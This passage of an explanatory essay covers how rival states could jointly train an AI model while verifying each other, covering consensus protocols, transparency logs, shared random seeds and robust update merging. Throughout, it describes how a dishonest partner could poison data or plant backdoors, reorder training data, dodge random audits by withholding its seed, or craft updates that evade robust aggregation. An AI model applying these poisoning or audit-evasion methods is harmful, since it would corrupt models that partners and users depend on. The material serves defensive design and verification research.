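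Plans for joint AI projects tend to be more specific about money and membership than about how members would check one another. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue that "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing but too little to keep pace alone with the United States and China, should pool their resources. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. The partnership would have a few core sites, shared costs and benefits, and appointed leaders overseen by the members. The blueprint leaves choices such as the voting rule to the founders.

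Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to use as little foreign computing as possible, partly because a foreign provider could manipulate the model's behaviour. The same reasoning applies between members, since a data centre in D's country is foreign to A. Abecassis and colleagues also point to work by GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only model updates. Allen and colleagues note that even with honest participants, federated learning requires heavy communication and produces less accurate models than central training.

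Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific, though the research organisation presents it as work in progress. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Its draft treaty names nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get no votes.

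Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the aims that developers train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty mentions only the votes. Under that rule, if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only the countries' equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could take major decisions alone too.

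Forethought adds technical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. This would protect the weights in storage, but chips normally work on unencrypted weights during training, and half the project's computing would be on US soil. The project would also contract development out to one or more companies, whose staff every founder would have to trust.

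In *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together while an international agency monitors national regulation. Belfield suggests a possible analogy with the Joint Strike Fighter, a US-led combat aircraft programme in which the United States has first access to the advanced capabilities and its allies have limited access. Such a project would not meet the requirement of joint release. Taylor and Tan, in *AI Multilateralism*, propose starting smaller, with co-owned computing, data and models for a few middle powers and pilots in areas such as biosecurity monitoring.

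All of these plans assume that countries are willing to build together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate more easily on verification methods and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. The latter two give a rival more chances to learn secrets or tamper with systems. Even joint work on verification is risky, because a participant could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find bugs. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another and lets the observed country inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own.

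Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared research cluster could serve as a trial for verifiable computing. That would be a sensible first project for A, B, C and D, because a failure would harm them much less than a compromised model in use. Large joint projects can be slow, however, and Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the international fusion experiment, is nine years behind schedule.

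### When a simpler arrangement would do

The four parties could let A train the model while the others inspect, so that they don't have to merge work across sites or agree on every step. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an operator with special chips could prove that a run met set requirements without revealing its exact parameters or test results. Alternatively, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests, the parties could rerun a small part of the training in a data centre they all trust. The paper predicts that this would take one to six years to develop and that mutual confidence in existing chips would be hard to gain.

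Inspection would be enough if B, C and D mainly want to confirm the size of the run, the kinds of data or the tests that A carried out. If they fear a planted loyalty, they still need fixed inputs, joint randomness, correct execution and trustworthy components, so inspection saves less work than it seems to. Inspection also cannot guarantee access, because even a perfect audit of the training would not prevent a model from being suspended later. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, a US export-control directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the controls were lifted.

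Separate national models remove the need to trust a partner's training. Each party can also buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for governments. Separate models are the better choice for countries that can afford good enough ones and don't need a common one. Abecassis and colleagues object that national efforts duplicate infrastructure and remain behind the leading models. Countries with separate models may still want limits on what the others build. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that many agreements on such limits could be verifiable without speculative advances in technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that testing public products would miss systems that a state runs in secret, so verification has to include more than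 those tests. Separate models are also not enough when the parties want one system whose answers they all accept, for example to monitor a treaty between them.

Ordinary insider-threat controls are the cheapest option. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any deployment and any change to the data sets or filters, that storage prevent later edits, and that teams plant known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for two-person approval of sensitive operations on weights and keys, and suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. These measures have drawbacks. Dividing the filtering work between teams keeps an insider from learning the whole system, but it slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand all of it.

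Such controls can be enough when the organisation is honest and the threat is a lone employee, as in the ByteDance case. They are much weaker against the organisation's own leaders, who can often override them, as Banerjee and Aarne observe. Two approvers who both work for D are effectively one party. If one of them works for A instead, neither organisation can act alone, and the control becomes a small quorum.

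## Agreeing on one record and on shared randomness

A quorum works only if everyone counts the same votes. If A, B, C and D just emailed one another signed messages, D could tell A that it approves one specification and tell B that it approves a different one. A message that reached C late could also leave C with a different history of the run. Consensus protocols keep the honest parties' records consistent despite both problems.

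The record is a numbered list of entries, such as "the state after step 5,000 has hash H". A protocol achieves Byzantine agreement on the list if it is both safe and live whatever the Byzantine parties do. For a numbered list, the two conditions are:

- Safety. No two honest parties ever accept different entries at the same position.
- Liveness. Every valid entry that an honest party proposes eventually gets a position in the list, and every honest party accepts it there.

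Either condition is easy to meet alone. Parties who never accept anything are safe, and parties who accept whatever arrives first make progress.

### Why three signatures out of four

Let q be the number of signatures that makes an entry final. The f Byzantine parties may say nothing at all, so the others must be able to decide without them, and q can be at most n − f. To rule out conflicting decisions, any two quorums must also share at least one honest party, because an honest party will not sign two different entries for the same position. Two groups of q parties drawn from n share at least 2q − n members. Up to f of those may be dishonest, so 2q − n must be at least f + 1. With q = n − f, this becomes

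2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ 3f + 1

If n = 3f + 1, the quorum is 2f + 1, and two quorums share at least

(2f + 1) + (2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

parties, of whom at least one is honest. For the four organisations, the overlap is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Suppose D wants two conflicting versions of entry 12. It gets A and B to sign one of them. The other needs C, D and either A or B, but A and B have already signed and refuse.

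Three parties are too few. If A, B and D must be able to continue when one of them is silent, two signatures have to be enough. D can then sign one version with A and another with B, and both versions look final.

The guarantee also fails if both C and D are dishonest, because they can sign one version with A and another with B. But when A and B compare records, they will find that C and D each signed contradictory statements, which proves that both cheated.

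### One decision, step by step

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) described the protocol now known as PBFT. It runs in numbered periods called views, each with one leader. Suppose A is the leader and the group has to record the hash H of the state after step 5,000 as entry 12.

1. Pre-prepare. A sends the others a signed proposal that entry 12 is H.
2. Prepare. B, C and D each check the signature, the view number and that they have not accepted a different proposal for entry 12 in this view. They then send everyone a signed message in support of H. A party has prepared H once it holds A's proposal and two matching messages from different parties other than A. One of the two can be its own.
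3. Commit. Each party that has prepared H sends everyone a signed commit message. When a party holds three matching commit messages, counting its own, entry 12 is final for that party. It acts on the entry once all earlier entries are final too.

After the prepare step, B knows that three parties support H, so no other proposal can win in this view. But B does not know whether anyone else has seen that evidence. If A failed at that moment and B acted on H, the next leader might propose something else. Three commit messages mean that at least two honest parties hold the evidence, and the next leader must hear from at least one of them.

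### Replacing a bad leader

Now suppose D is the leader. It proposes H to A and B, and a different hash to C. A and B prepare H, while C finds no support for the hash it received. D then withholds its commit message, so A and B are one commit message short and nothing becomes final.

When their timers run out, A, B and C stop taking part in D's view, and each sends a view-change message containing its evidence for any entry it has prepared. The next leader in a fixed rotation must collect three of these messages, including its own. Any three of the four parties include A or B, so at least one of the messages contains the evidence for H, and the new leader has to propose H again. It must also publish the messages it relied on, so the others can repeat the calculation and catch it if it drops H. If nobody has evidence for a position, the leader fills it with an empty entry.

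D could also send its commit message only to A. A would then treat H as final while B and C were still waiting. When B and C ask for a new leader, A joins them even though its own timer has not run out, because at least one of any two parties who ask must be honest. A request from D alone cannot remove an honest leader. The waiting time doubles after each failed change so that a slow network does not cause endless replacements.

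Castro and Liskov tested PBFT by using it to run a file system on several machines. It was 3 per cent slower than a standard file system on one machine, though the code they tested left out leader replacement. In the shared training run, the entries are tiny and each training step involves far more work than a few rounds of messages, so PBFT's speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

In PBFT, the number of signatures that the parties must send to change leaders grows with the cube of the group's size. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) reduced this so that the number grows only in proportion to the group's size. Parties send their votes to the leader, who combines them into one certificate, and a third round of voting lets a new leader continue from the most recent certificate it has received. According to *Deconstructing Blockchains* (2019), the consensus protocol of Facebook's Libra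 blockchain builds on HotStuff. With four parties the reduction is small, and the choice of protocol should depend more on how thoroughly people have examined the software. Yin and colleagues note that researchers found a safety violation in Zyzzyva, another protocol of this family, after other systems had adopted it.

### What the network can prevent

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long and one party may stop without warning. This holds even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives, because the other parties cannot tell whether a silent party has stopped or is just slow.

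Fischer and colleagues first show that some starting point allows both outcomes. Suppose four parties, A, B, C and D, each start with a 0 or a 1, and that four 0s lead to the decision 0 and four 1s to the decision 1. Change the starting values from 0 to 1 one party at a time. If every starting point allowed only one outcome, the outcome would have to switch at some step, say when C's value changes. But if C is silent, the other three see the same thing before and after the change, so they must reach the same decision in both cases. At least one of the two starting points therefore allows both outcomes. Fischer and colleagues then show that someone who controls the delays can order the messages so that both outcomes remain possible forever.

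Protocols avoid this result by assuming a little more. Some use random choices, so that the probability of never deciding is zero. PBFT and HotStuff assume that message delays eventually stop growing out of control. They need this assumption only to guarantee progress, and they remain safe however long messages take. If D can jam the network, it can therefore stall the run, but it can't make honest participants accept conflicting records.

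Signatures prevent D from forging A's votes, but they do not reduce the number of parties needed when delays are unpredictable. If every message reliably arrives by a known deadline, signatures allow three parties to tolerate one dishonest member. However, an attacker may be able to make honest parties miss the deadline. Castro and Liskov criticise earlier systems because an attacker could slow down honest machines until the group excluded them as faulty.

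### Two rivals

Suppose the only parties are A and D, two states that distrust each other. If one signature is enough, each can write its own history. If both must sign, every entry has the honest party's signature, so neither can cheat the other, but either can stop the run by refusing to sign. No voting rule avoids this choice. For two parties, the formula n ≥ 3f + 1 gives f = 0, which means the protocol can't tolerate even one faulty party.

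The rivals can make a deadlock less damaging by agreeing in advance what happens when one refuses to sign. For example, training could stop at the last state both signed, and each side could keep whatever it needs to check the run up to that point.

They could also bring in neutral parties. A single neutral with a casting vote would decide every dispute, and if it were dishonest, it could sign one history with A and a different one with D. Two neutrals would make a group of four with a quorum of three. But A and the neutrals could then outvote D, which a state may refuse to accept on important matters. A reasonable compromise is to let the quorum decide questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a file matches its hash, and to require both rivals to agree on anything that involves judgement.

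### Logs that expose lies but do not settle disputes

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot change unnoticed. The best-known logs record the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. *RFC 9162*, the standard for these logs, uses Merkle trees to prove that a newer version of a log contains all of an older one. Suppose a log with four entries has root R. After four more entries, the new root is the hash of R combined with the root of the new four. If the operator supplies the root of the new four, anyone who saved R can compute this hash and compare it with the new root to check that the old entries are unchanged.

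This does not stop an operator from keeping two logs that both pass the test and showing different logs to different visitors. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) describes the certificate system as still vulnerable to this attack. In *can i get a witness network*, transparency.dev describes a defence in which independent witnesses check that each new version of the log extends the last and compare what they have seen. They can also sign the versions they have checked. Suppose the four organisations are the witnesses, the operator shows one version to A and B and the other to C, and D signs both. One version then has three signatures and the other has two, so a user who requires three, the same quorum as before, cannot accept both.

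The user's software must check that signatures come from different witnesses. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking signed software. Users could require confirmation from several logs, but versions before 1.2.0 counted log entries without checking that they came from different logs. One compromised log could therefore satisfy the requirement alone. The same mistake in the shared run would let D form a quorum with three keys of its own.

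If D submits two different hashes for the state after step 5,000, an honest log publishes both. Everyone can then see that D has contradicted itself, but the four parties still need consensus to decide which state to continue from. A log is more useful to people outside the group, such as users who want to confirm that everyone received the same released model. *Auditing Key Transparency*, by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, describes a comparable service for WhatsApp, which keeps a log of its users' encryption keys. The internet company Cloudflare audits the log, checking among other things that updates are unique and in order.

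### What goes on the record, and who keeps the data

The data and model states are too large for the shared record, and much of the data is private, so the record contains commitments to them instead.

| On the record | Kept elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Merkle root of each party's data | The documents |
| Hash of the code and settings | The code and its dependencies |
| Contributions to the random seeds, and the resulting seeds | Lists of batches, which anyone with the data can recompute |
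| Hash of the state at each checkpoint | Weights and optimiser state |
| Votes, complaints and their outcomes | Evidence too large or too private to publish |

An entry takes 256 bytes if it contains two 32-byte hashes, one for the new state and one linking to the previous entry, and three 64-byte signatures. Even with an entry for every step, 100,000 steps would need about 26 megabytes, compared with 9.6 petabytes for the states themselves in the earlier example.

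Lost data cannot be recovered from a commitment to it. D could commit to its documents, take part in the run and then claim to have lost them when A wants to check a step. The parties can prevent this by signing an entry only after receiving the data and checking it against the hash. Three signatures then mean that at least two honest parties hold a copy. Castro and Liskov apply the same reasoning to saved states. A machine that has fallen behind can always recover, because honest machines hold any state that a quorum has certified.

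Erasure coding takes less space than storing four full copies. It encodes the data into pieces, only some of which are needed to rebuild it. Suppose the two halves of a file are the numbers 3 and 5. A stores 3, B stores 5, C stores their sum, 8, and D stores 3 + 2 × 5 = 13. Any two pieces are enough to recover the file. For example, subtracting C's 8 from D's 13 gives 5, and subtracting 5 from 8 gives 3. Each piece is half the size of the file, so the group stores the equivalent of two copies instead of four. If three parties confirm that they have their pieces and one of them is lying, the other two can still rebuild the file.

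The party that supplies the file might hand out pieces that do not fit together, so the parties need the hash of every piece on the record. After rebuilding the file, they divide it again and compare the new hashes with the recorded ones. Private data also needs encryption, and D must not be the only one with the key, or it could withhold the key and make the data unusable.

### Why the order of the data needs a shared seed

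The ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues shows why no single party should choose the seed. The attacker can work without seeing the model. It trains a smaller one alongside it on the same batches, ranks the examples by how badly the smaller model predicts them, and supplies them in a harmful order, such as easiest first. D could do this with only the shared data and control of the order. In one test, the attacker interfered only at the tenth pass through the data, and an image classifier was still about 3 percentage points worse at the hundredth.

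With fresh batches for every pass, reordering whole batches lowered the small image classifier's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, far less than when the attacker reused the batches from the first pass. But rearranging individual images still lowered accuracy by at least 55 points under some of the sorting rules. The shared seed should therefore determine where every example goes, not just the order of finished batches.

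To plant the hidden trigger in the same study, the attacker had to repeat some images and leave out others, not just reorder them. The parties can block this method by checking that each example appears exactly once in every pass.

It is less clear how much a bad order could harm a large language model. In a September 2026 experiment, *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) found that a hostile order lowered accuracy modestly but did not stop the model from learning. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) gives evidence that order matters, since language models trained on text ordered by measures of difficulty did better than models trained on the same text shuffled. That order was meant to help, so the result does not show that an attacker could do serious damage. LeDoux found that order had a large effect on individual updates in the toy task even with random shuffling, but the effects mostly cancelled out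 over many steps. This cancellation is a reason to make the order unpredictable as well as fixed.

### Drawing random numbers together

The simplest joint method is commit and reveal. Each party picks a long random number and posts a commitment to it on the shared record. When all four commitments are posted, everyone reveals their number, and the hash of the four numbers becomes the seed. D has to choose its number before seeing the others, so one honest party's number is enough to make the result unpredictable.

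The weakness is that D can reveal last. Suppose the group needs one random bit and D wants a 1. After the others have revealed, D works out the result privately. Half the time it is 1, and D reveals. Otherwise D claims that its computer has failed, and the group computes the bit from the other three numbers. That gives another even chance of a 1, so D gets its way with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

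If the group starts again each time and lets D back in, D can keep trying until it succeeds.

A second chance at the seed is especially useful for avoiding an audit. Suppose the seed selects each training step for checking with a probability of 10 per cent, and D has altered one step. If the seed selects that step, D withholds its number in the hope that the next seed won't. The group then catches the altered step only if both seeds select it, which reduces the chance of detection from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The others can see that D failed to reveal its number, but they can't tell whether D cheated or its machine broke.

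One remedy is to let the others recover D's number. Before anyone reveals, each party splits its number into four shares, any two of which are enough to rebuild it, and gives one share to each party. The group uses only numbers whose shares it has checked. If D then refuses to reveal, two honest parties can combine their shares to rebuild D's number.

A threshold beacon produces a series of random numbers after a single setup. It uses a threshold signature, in which each party holds a share of one private key and a set number of parties must cooperate to sign. The parties sign an agreed message, such as "seed for stage 2", and the hash of the signature becomes the seed. The signature scheme must allow only one valid signature per message, so that the seed is the same whichever parties sign. If the scheme needs three shares, D cannot predict the seed even with C's help, or stop the others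 from producing it by staying silent. The public service drand, which several organisations run together, works this way.

The parties must create the key shares jointly, because anyone who knew the whole key could compute every future seed. Collusion is a serious risk because three parties together could also compute all the seeds in advance, without leaving a trace.

A verifiable delay function instead keeps the last party from knowing the outcome when it chooses whether to reveal. The function takes a long time to compute, even with many computers, but the result is quick to check. A common design starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so the work can't be split among computers. If the parties have ten minutes to reveal and the function takes an hour, D must decide whether to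 reveal before it can know the outcome.

The delay disappears for anyone who knows the prime factors of N. For example, if N = 77 and the starting value is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that the answer is 2⁴ = 16 without doing the ten squarings. The parties therefore need to create N so that nobody learns its factors, or use a type of arithmetic that has no such shortcut. They also have to allow for D owning a much faster chip than anyone else.

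Delay functions are particularly useful to two rivals because they need only one honest contribution, whereas threshold beacons need enough parties to cooperate. Without a delay function, two parties exchanging messages cannot completely remove the advantage of stopping early.

### Voting in open networks

All of these protocols need a known list of parties. Open networks have no such list, so to keep fake identities from deciding the vote, they tie votes to a resource that is hard to duplicate, such as computing work in Bitcoin. Yin and colleagues point out that Bitcoin's decisions are never strictly final and only become less likely to change over time.

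In stake-weighted systems, participants instead lock up a cryptocurrency, and their votes count in proportion to the amount. The quorum rule then applies to stake rather than to parties, so a Byzantine protocol is safe if dishonest participants hold less than a third of the stake. Many systems also confiscate the stake of anyone who signs conflicting entries. D gains no votes by creating more identities, but it can buy more stake. If D holds 40 per cent, it can block every decision alone, and it may consider the cost worthwhile for influence over an important model.

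*Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) proposes an open network in which participants repeat one another's training. A client publishes the model's architecture, the data divided into batches, a seed and the number of confirmations it wants, and deposits a fee it cannot withdraw. A participant who runs a training stage also computes a secret from the errors on individual examples, which ordinary training discards. Knowing the secret is meant to prove that the participant did the work. However, anyone who has computed the secret can share it, so several confirmations may come from one computation. The client also chooses the seed, which is acceptable if only the client will rely on the model but not if four rivals will.

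In Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency, participants called validators score the contributions of others, called miners, and the scores determine the miners' pay. Roughly, the network finds the highest score for each miner that validators with at least half of the stake would support, and lowers any higher score to that level. Suppose validators A, B and C each hold 20 per cent of the stake and D holds 40 per cent. D gives its own miner 0.9 and the others give it 0.1. Only D supports a score above 0.1, and it holds less than half of the stake, so the network lowers its score to 0.1. If D increases its share to 55 per cent, the network leaves its score at 0.9.

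Validators earn more when they agree with the rest, so they can save effort by copying other validators' scores. Bittensor uses a form of commit and reveal to hide new scores until they are out of date, but this does little to prevent copying if good scores rarely change. The scores also can't be checked against an exact answer, because the value of a contribution depends on what the validators decide to measure. A majority that favours D's products could reward miners for making the model favour those products too.

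### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Honest parties can agree completely and still produce a false record. Suppose A, B, C and D test their model on 1,000 questions. It answers 740 correctly, gets 90 wrong and leaves 170 blank. All four use the same scoring program, which has a bug that counts blank answers as correct. Each party therefore gets a score of 91 per cent instead of 74 and adds a valid signature to it.

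A dishonest leader can exploit the same gap. Castro and Liskov warn that a faulty leader may send the same incorrect value to everyone. The parties will agree on it unless they can check it. If D proposes a poisoned data set and the others check only that the file matches its hash, PBFT will correctly record that they approved the poisoned data.

Castro and Liskov recommend that each machine run different software under a different administrator, so that one bug or intruder does not affect them all. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review with the same title as their paper, notes that separate programmers tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places, which makes this protection less reliable. Independent software also makes the rounding problem worse. The four parties can share one program and risk its bugs, or use different programs and tolerate small mismatches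 between their results.

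## Combining contributions when some are dishonest

Consensus gives A, B, C and D one agreed list of their proposals, which they still have to merge into a single change to the model. When they vote on a file's hash, honest parties all give the same answer, so a different answer reveals a mistake or a lie. But each party calculates its update, the change it proposes to the weights, from its own share of the batch, so even honest updates differ because they are based on different texts.

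*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) explains why agreement alone does not solve this. If all four parties compute the update from the same data, they repeat the same work and gain nothing by sharing it. If they vote on an update that one of them computed, they cannot tell whether it came from real data. Blanchard and colleagues instead look for a merging rule that limits the effect of a few bad updates, and they assume that a reliable central server applies it. The four parties do not need this server, because each can apply the same rule to the agreed list and compare the results.

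### Four updates to one weight

Suppose A, B and C propose raising a weight by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and D proposes raising it by 100. The mean of the four is 25.75. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 1.05, close to the average of the three honest proposals, 1.0.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that a fixed weighted average cannot withstand even one dishonest party. If D sees the other updates first, it can produce any average U by sending 4U minus their sum. In the earlier example, D brought the average down to −1 this way by sending −7. The parties can make this harder by committing to their updates before anyone reveals one, but D can still estimate the others' updates from the shared model and similar text.

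Now suppose D sends 0.9. No rule can identify this value as false, because C honestly sent the same one. The median falls to 0.95 and the mean to 0.975, so the median is further from the honest average than the mean is. The shift is small, but D can repeat it at every step.

### Rules for merging

A real update contains one number for each weight in the model. The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each weight separately. If xᵢₖ is party i's proposal for weight k, the merged value is

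gₖ = median(x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ)

The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest proposals for each weight and averages the rest:

gₖ = (sum of the remaining proposals) / (n − 2b)

With four parties and b = 1, both rules average the two middle values, so they are the same rule.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, work out how accurate these rules can be when each of n parties holds N examples from the same source and a fraction α of the parties is dishonest. If the error surface has the shape of a single bowl, no method can guarantee an error smaller than about

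α/√N + 1/√(nN)

The trimmed mean achieves this up to constants and logarithmic factors. The median does too if each party has at least about as many examples as there are parties. More data therefore reduces the harm D can do, as long as everyone's data comes from the same source.

The number of weights, d, can also affect the error. Under weaker assumptions about how honest updates vary, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives a worst-case error for both rules that is √d times the best achievable. For a model with eight billion weights, √d is about 90,000.

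Krum treats each update as a whole. A simple version would choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two dishonest parties can defeat it. Suppose a fifth party, E, colludes with D. D sends 100 and E sends 25.75, the mean of the other four. E's value now has the smallest total, so the rule chooses it. Krum avoids this by ignoring the most distant updates. Each update gets the score

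s(i) = Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to xᵢ. Krum selects the update with the lowest score.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum selects points, on average, in roughly the right direction if honest updates vary little compared with their size and n is at least 2f + 3. With one dishonest party, this requires at least five parties, and the running example has only four. Among four parties, each score depends on a single neighbour, so D can copy B's update, which gives both a score of zero and makes Krum select that update over A's and C's. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Krum to use the n − f closest updates and proves a guarantee whenever fewer than half of the parties are dishonest. Four parties can use that version, but it still selects only one update, so the work of computing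 the others is wasted.

Centred clipping comes from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. It starts from a guess v, normally the previous merged update, and limits how far each party can pull the result away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

If the guess v is 1.0 and the limit τ is 0.2, the original four updates differ from v by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 99. The rule cuts the 99 to 0.2, so the result is 1.05. In one pass, D can shift the result by at most τ/n, or 0.05. The rule also works with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates.

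Karimireddy and colleagues prove that clipping works when up to 10 per cent of the parties are dishonest. One dishonest party in four exceeds that limit, so the four parties would be relying on experiments instead of a guarantee. In the paper's experiments, clipping did best against almost every attack, including when 5 of 25 machines were dishonest, so the 10 per cent limit may be stricter than necessary.

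### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

An attacker can do damage without sending extreme values. In one attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues attribute to Baruch and colleagues, D estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest updates and sends μ − zσ, choosing z small enough that its update blends in. The honest updates 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so with z = 1, D sends 0.9, as in the example above.

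When honest updates disagree about the direction, attackers can defeat the median even with crude values. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest updates, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median −0.1, so the weight moves the wrong way. If only the first attacker participates, the median is 0 and the weight does not move.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that rules that use only the current round's contributions can leave a permanent error, because small biases add up over time. Their proof requires at least four dishonest machines, so it does not cover the running example, but the bias from D's repeated 0.9 adds up in the same way.

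Their remedy is for each party to send a running average of its updates, called momentum:

mᵢ = (1 − β) × new update + β × previous mᵢ

With β = 0.99, this averages roughly the last 100 updates. Random differences between honest parties mostly cancel, so a spread of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 or less. D's steady bias of −0.1 does not shrink, so it stands out. The method works only if the same parties remain dishonest throughout and D cannot return under a new name. A closed group of four organisations can ensure the second condition, but the first is less certain because an intruder could move from one organisation to another.

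### When the parties' data differ

Momentum cancels random noise but not lasting differences between data sets. Suppose A, B and D propose 0 for a weight and C proposes 1, perhaps because only C has texts in a particular language. If C is dishonest, the correct result is 0. If D is dishonest and has copied A, the correct result is the average of 0, 0 and 1, which is 1/3. The proposals are the same in both cases, so a rule that gets the first case exactly right also returns 0 in the second and loses C's contribution.

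*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general measure. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if its squared error is never more than κ times the variance of the honest updates. In the second case of the example, the squared error is (1/3)² = 1/9 and the variance of 0, 0 and 1 is 2/9, so κ is at least 1/2. For n parties of which f are dishonest, the smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f), which is also 1/2 when one of four parties is dishonest.

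They then show what this means for training. After T steps of full gradient descent with a suitable step size, the model satisfies

‖slope of the honest parties' average error‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

where G² limits how much the honest parties' gradients differ and C depends on the starting point and the smoothness of the error surface. Longer training shrinks the second term but leaves the first. Nor can a better algorithm remove it: in the worst case, every method leaves a squared slope of at least the order of (f/n)G².

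Copying an honest party is also an effective attack in practice. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Five of the 25 machines were dishonest, and different honest machines held different digits.

| Merging rule | Accuracy under the copying attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
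| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Plain averaging did best because the attackers sent genuine updates, while Krum and the median discarded useful ones. Bucketing groups the updates at random, here in pairs, and averages each group before applying the aggregation rule. This makes the rule's inputs more alike, but it also mixes dishonest updates with honest ones. With four parties, pairing leaves only two averages, and one contains D's update, so there is no honest majority.

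Allouah and colleagues replace each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting itself as one of them. This keeps an honest majority among four parties and improves the theoretical guarantee. In the language example, though, the proposals 0, 0, 0 and 1 become 0, 0, 0 and 1/3, so the median is still 0.

The limit does not apply if one model can fit every honest party's data at once, because their gradients then all approach zero near the solution and an attacker's update becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues expect most large neural networks to meet this condition. It is doubtful that a language model meets it during its main training, because no model can predict every next word and the honest parties' updates keep differing.

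A more practical remedy is to pool the text and divide it at random, so that each party's share resembles the others'. This requires the parties to show one another their data, and if they do, they could also recompute one another's updates.

### Sabotage and covert influence

All of these guarantees concern the honest parties' average error. If a trigger phrase never occurs in their data, that average does not depend on how the model responds to the phrase. Training can converge perfectly by this measure and still produce a model with a backdoor.

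D can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned documents to its normal data and following the training procedure exactly. The resulting update resembles one from an honest party with unusual data, and a good rule should not discard such updates. A robust rule can still make D's task harder. If the honest parties barely change a weight, the median keeps D from changing it much in one step. But D can make small changes over many steps, and nobody has shown that these limits are tight enough to rule out a backdoor.

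*Learning from History* calls backdoor attacks "orthogonal" to the attacks it studies. Karimireddy and colleagues say their work on bucketing focuses on the model's overall accuracy, and they describe targeted backdoors as an open problem that differences in data make worse.

Newer defences improve on the early rules but do not close this gap. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that places strong limits on bias and runs in time almost proportional to the size of its input, which makes it usable on large networks. In the paper's experiments, the rule neutralised many existing poisoning attacks with little loss of accuracy, but an attacker who knows the rule may design a new attack against it.

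*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for language models that uses earlier checkpoints and the relationships between participants' updates to find and suppress inconsistent updates. It reports 1.21 per cent better accuracy and 13.34 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than existing defences. Both figures measure general quality, not whether a rare trigger would survive the defence.

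### Training runs over the internet

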